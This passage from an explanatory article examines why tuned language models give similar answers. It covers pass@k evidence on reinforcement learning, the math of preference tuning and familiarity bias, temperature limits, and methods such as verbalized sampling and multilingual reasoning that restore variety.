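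The strongest evidence for the narrower view is that gains often shrink or reverse with many attempts. He and colleagues found that standard methods raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-8B-Base but eventually fell below the base model as k grew. On AIME 2025, one of them was already worse than the base model beyond four attempts. They also report results for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after two kinds of further training:

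| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.3% | 79.8% | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| ProRLv2, standard reinforcement learning at length | 52.6% | 79.2% | 35.2% | 59.7% |
| Random policy valuation | 42.2% | 80.6% | 31.2% | 64.4% |

ProRLv2 used about 16,000 GPU-hours and greatly improved the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, but barely changed the share of problems solved within 64 attempts. The whole-text samplers described earlier fit the same view, because the best of them came close to the performance of reinforcement learning on MATH500 without any training.

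Other results suggest that the limit depends on the training method. Qwen3-8B-Base trained with random policy valuation beat both the original base model and the standard methods at large k. Its pass@256, averaged over three competitions, was 16.8 points above that of the best standard method. Zhuang and colleagues found that even ordinary training at a fixed temperature raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 44.4% to at least 51.7%, though it made little difference on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues also report gains at large k, but their baseline had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

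He and colleagues go further and argue that their method finds new strategies. On one counting problem, the base model used two strategies in 32 samples and the trained model used four. But 32 samples are too few to show that the base model lacked the other two, because a strategy with a 2% probability would be missing from that many about half the time.

Pass@k can also overstate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. A base model whose guesses are more varied is more likely to include the right answer by luck, and reinforcement learning may reduce pass@256 partly by removing these lucky guesses. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would help show how much of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses and how much from a loss of ability.

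In recent theory, the outcome depends on both the problem and the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) models reasoning as a chain of simple tasks with a reward only for the final answer. If the base model is poor, a correct intermediate step may not lead to a correct answer often enough for training to favour that step. The paper proves that reinforcement learning can then fail to learn even very simple combinations of tasks. A higher rollout temperature would sample a rare correct step more often, but it could also cause more errors in later steps and so weaken the link between the correct step and the reward.

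## Why do tuned models give similar answers even at high temperature?

Tuned models give similar answers because further training can put so much of the probability on one idea that ordinary temperatures rarely produce the alternatives. Part of the cause may be that raters prefer familiar text, and training on their preferences has the same effect on whole answers as a lower temperature. Raising the token temperature afterwards mostly changes the wording and eventually adds errors. Asking for several answers at once, or having the model reason in several languages, often produces more variety.

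### What preference tuning aims for

In preference tuning, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward r to each answer. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

so an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons. Training then increases the average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Write π₀(y) for the original probability of a whole answer y, π(y) for the tuned probability and b for the weight of the penalty. Training maximises

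Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tuned model from the original. To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it turns the objective into

b log Z − b × KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the tuned model, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best tuned model therefore gives each answer its original probability times exp(r/b), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, is designed to reach the same optimum without fitting a separate reward model.

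*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the original model did, but that probability can be tiny. With b = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

### Familiarity as a hidden temperature

If several answers earn exactly the same reward, the formula keeps their original proportions. This changes if raters favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model such a bias by adding c × log π₀(y) to the true quality of an answer, on the assumption that text the original model finds likely is text that people find familiar. The optimum becomes

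π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/b) × exp(quality/b)

Among answers of equal quality, tuning only raises the original model's probabilities to a power and rescales them. This is the same as sampling whole answers from the original model at a temperature of b/(b + c), which is below 1 whenever c is positive.

Suppose the original model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 10%, and all three comparisons are equally good. With c = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the exponent is 3, and the tuned model's shares become 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. Halving the penalty weight b raises the exponent to 5 and reduces the weaver to about one answer in 8,000.

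#### Evidence for the bias

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher likelihood under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of c was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood difference raised the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

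They also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets, using five base models. The preferred answer was the more likely one in about 54% to 62% of pairs. This second test is weaker because it doesn't control for quality, and GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences in one dataset.

Even in the first test, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more helpful and more likely under a base model, so some of the measured bias could be a preference for good writing.

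The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted c to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals only 0.0057 on the total. With a penalty weight of b = 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.06, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.95, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7 and a temperature of 0.15. For a five-token answer, the exponent would be about 2.1. The measured bias could therefore sharpen short answers strongly, but it would have little effect on long ones unless b were much smaller.

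#### Other causes

Much of the loss of variety can happen before any preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by checkpoints from successive training stages of Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.8% after preference tuning with DPO. About 70% of the drop came from fine-tuning on example answers, which involves no comparisons between answers.

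Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same with a different test. They asked models to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for the other, and measured the error by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For Mistral-7B, whose public description mentions fine-tuning on examples but no preference tuning, the average error rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the instruction-tuned version. For OLMo-2, it rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

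Preference tuning still makes answers more similar. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured agreement between copies of a model that made forecasts independently. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, agreement rose from 0.47 before DPO to 0.75 after it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists other possible causes, including the fixed template that marks the turns of a conversation.

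Collapse isn't inevitable either. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), outputs can be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset. Familiarity bias is a plausible contributor to collapse, but the evidence doesn't show that it's the main cause.

### Why a higher token temperature may not restore variety

If tuning only raised the probabilities of whole answers to a power, sampling whole answers at a temperature equal to that power would undo it. Ordinary sampling applies the temperature to each token separately, so it does not reverse the change, and it also makes errors more likely.

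Suppose a tuned model continues "Time is a" with "river" 99.9% of the time. Ten other good comparisons share 0.09%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01%.

| Temperature | river | Ten other good comparisons | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 93.8% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 4.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 1.9% | 93.7% |

Together, the other ten good comparisons never get more than about 4.5% of the probability, whatever the temperature. Truncation doesn't help. At T = 2, each is still less than 1% as likely as "river", so min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would remove all ten along with the unsuitable tokens.

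The same model can still vary its wording. Suppose the rest of the sentence has 20 positions where either of two words would do, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Two samples that both begin with "river" would match word for word in only about one in 54,000 pairs. But at T = 1, both samples would compare time to a river in 99.8% of all pairs. Raising the temperature to 1.5 shifts the 70/30 choices to 64/36 and produces more rewording, while "river" keeps a probability of almost 94%. The model might therefore write "Time is a river that carries us" in one sample and "time is a river that bears us along" in another, but it would rarely write "Time is a thief", which expresses a different idea and requires another word where the tuned model almost always picks "river".

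#### Measured gaps

Real models' answers can vary even less than in this example. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 at T = 1, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. When they asked it to choose one option with probability 70% and another with probability 30%, it chose the first in all 200 calls.

They also measured the gap between the two highest logits, which ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 across their tests. With a gap of 14, restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still favor the top token by about 1,100 to 1.

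When GPT-4o answered survey questions as people with different backgrounds, raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the error in the distribution of answers by only 0.015. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested two models tuned with DPO on survey data at temperatures from 0 to 1, with 10,000 predictions at each setting. The measure of spread changed by at most 0.03, although temperatures above 1 might have had a larger effect.

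Raising the temperature does make answers more varied when the probabilities are less extreme. In the forecasting experiment, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the agreement between copies of the model from 0.85 to 0.54 without hurting accuracy. Even at 1.0, the copies' answers varied less than those of a group of different models.

### How similar are the answers?

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

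With T = 1.0 and top-p at 0.9, the average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. With T = 2.0 and min-p at 0.1, near-identical answers were less common, but the average still exceeded 0.8 in 61% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 at T = 1.0. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

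These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the same answers and found that answers to the same prompt with different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8 because both answers address the same request in a similar style. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request and style don't explain all of their similarity.

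Counting how often answers share an idea gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, again at T = 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 90.2% of the older models' answers from Jiang and colleagues. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

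Nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same prompts, partly because people hired online may use a language model to write them. The experiments therefore show that tuned models repeat ideas, but not how much more often than people would. Comparisons between base and tuned versions are better evidence that tuning reduces variety.

### Asking for several answers

A model that always gives the same joke may still be able to list five different ones. Verbalized sampling uses this ability by asking for several answers in a single response, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most likely response changes with the prompt, from a familiar joke when the prompt asks for one joke to a varied set when it asks for a set of jokes with probabilities.

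On poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. After DPO, the large Tulu-3 model scored about 30% for the variety of its poems with verbalized sampling, compared with 10.8% for direct requests. Human judges also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
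|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Across temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, verbalized sampling gave a better combination of quality and variety than either alternative, and changing the temperature could improve that combination further. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. It also takes more computation than generating a single answer.

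For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on simple questions with many valid answers. When the prompt asked GPT-4o for all the possible answers, its first 20 covered 67% of them, compared with 56% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Asking for probabilities may matter more in creative writing than in listing facts.

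This added variety can also make a model's outputs more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 mathematics questions, had another model solve them, and trained three smaller models on the results. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests before this training. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%. Questions requested as lists raised it to 34.3%, and questions requested as lists with probabilities raised it to 36.1%.

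#### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

A model's stated probabilities are most useful when the aim is to reproduce known frequencies. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's error was 0.52 when it chose one option per call, but 0.03 when it described the whole distribution. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, asking for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for questioning 100 simulated people. A program can then sample from the stated probabilities with an ordinary random number generator.

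When each simulated person needs a separate answer, changing the prompt helps more than changing the temperature. Shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the question reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spaces and punctuation had almost no effect.

#### Banning the usual answer

Telling a model to avoid its usual answers often makes it repeat a different one, as when GPT-4o replaced 42 with 37. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports the same effect in stories by 20 models, which overuse names such as Elara and Elias. Banning the common names made other names common and more than halved the share of generated names that real people have.

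One method has the model write a story with placeholders for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. A program chooses a set, penalising names it has already used often. This reduced the chance that two characters in the collection share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Unlike temperature, the program keeps track of earlier outputs, so it can limit repetition across thousands of separate requests.

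General requests for originality have a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, without changing the temperature. The embeddings became much more varied, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the classifiable answers. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

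### Reasoning in several languages

Another way to vary the ideas is to change the language a reasoning model thinks in. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, insert a short phrase in the chosen language at the start of the model's reasoning, then an English phrase before the final answer. The answer is in English, but the reasoning behind it can be in Hebrew, Norwegian or Chinese.

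One study sampled 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions at T = 0.6 and used a classifier to group functionally equivalent answers. Qwen3-8B gave an average of about 4.3 distinct answers per question when it reasoned in English, and 6.6 when it reasoned in a different language for each of the 15 answers. Mixing languages at T = 1 gave about as much variety as using only English at T = 2.

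GPT-4o mini scored answers from non-English reasoning one to two points lower for quality on a 100-point scale. Answers tended to vary more when the model reasoned in languages whose internal representations were further from those of English. With Hebrew alone, Qwen3-8B gave 6.2 distinct answers.

Xu and Zhang also compared methods on multiple-choice questions about values, scoring how evenly the answers were spread over the options, from 0 to 100:

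| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning, T = 0.6 | 40.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| English reasoning, T = 1.0 | 39.0 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| Asking for novel answers, T = 0.6 | 52.7 | 38.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Mixed languages, T = 0.6 | 59.0 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

Mixed languages did best on three of the four models, and asking for novel answers did best on Qwen3-32B. The higher temperature helped much less, except on DeepSeek-8B. The score measures only the spread of answers, not whether they match the views of any real population, so a model that answered at random would get 100.

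### Keeping variety during training

Changing the training objective can prevent a model's output distribution from collapsing, so that prompting doesn't have to work around the collapse. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, DPO greatly reduced the spread of predicted survey answers, but fine-tuning on examples and one form of reinforcement learning barely changed it. All three used the same respondents, which is evidence that the objective matters. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, training on examples brought the model's variety closer to the target, whether it started with too little or too much.

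Under the familiarity formula, a developer who knew c could bring the exponent back to 1 by subtracting c × log π₀(y) from the reward. In practice, c is uncertain, and subtracting too much would reward strange answers. Several methods change the preference data instead. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours answers that are both rare and good, and another method that gives unusual answers more weight in the loss.

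*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. If training treats the divided reward as fixed, the average update is the gradient of

Σ rᵢ log pᵢ

which is highest when each probability is proportional to its reward. Two equally good answers would therefore settle at equal frequencies, however common each was at the start. This has a cost in quality when rewards differ, because an answer with half the best reward would still appear half as often as the best one.

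Some methods reportedly cause little or no loss of quality. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite one that trains a model against overused words and phrases, which suppressed them with about 90% effectiveness and reduced quality by less than 1%. However, a model can avoid a phrase and still repeat the idea behind it.

In reasoning tasks, training can preserve variety and still improve answers. *Beyond Imitation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of self-distillation in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. The standard version pushes the model to imitate that solution even where its own reasoning was already valid. Zhao and colleagues instead show the copy a short explanation of the mistake and train the model only from the first wrong sentence onwards. Their models kept more varied reasoning and scored higher than models trained with standard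 self-distillation or reinforcement learning. This is possible because the answers can be checked, which lets the training procedure distinguish a different valid method from a mistake. For poems or jokes, it would have to rely on raters, who may prefer familiar ones.
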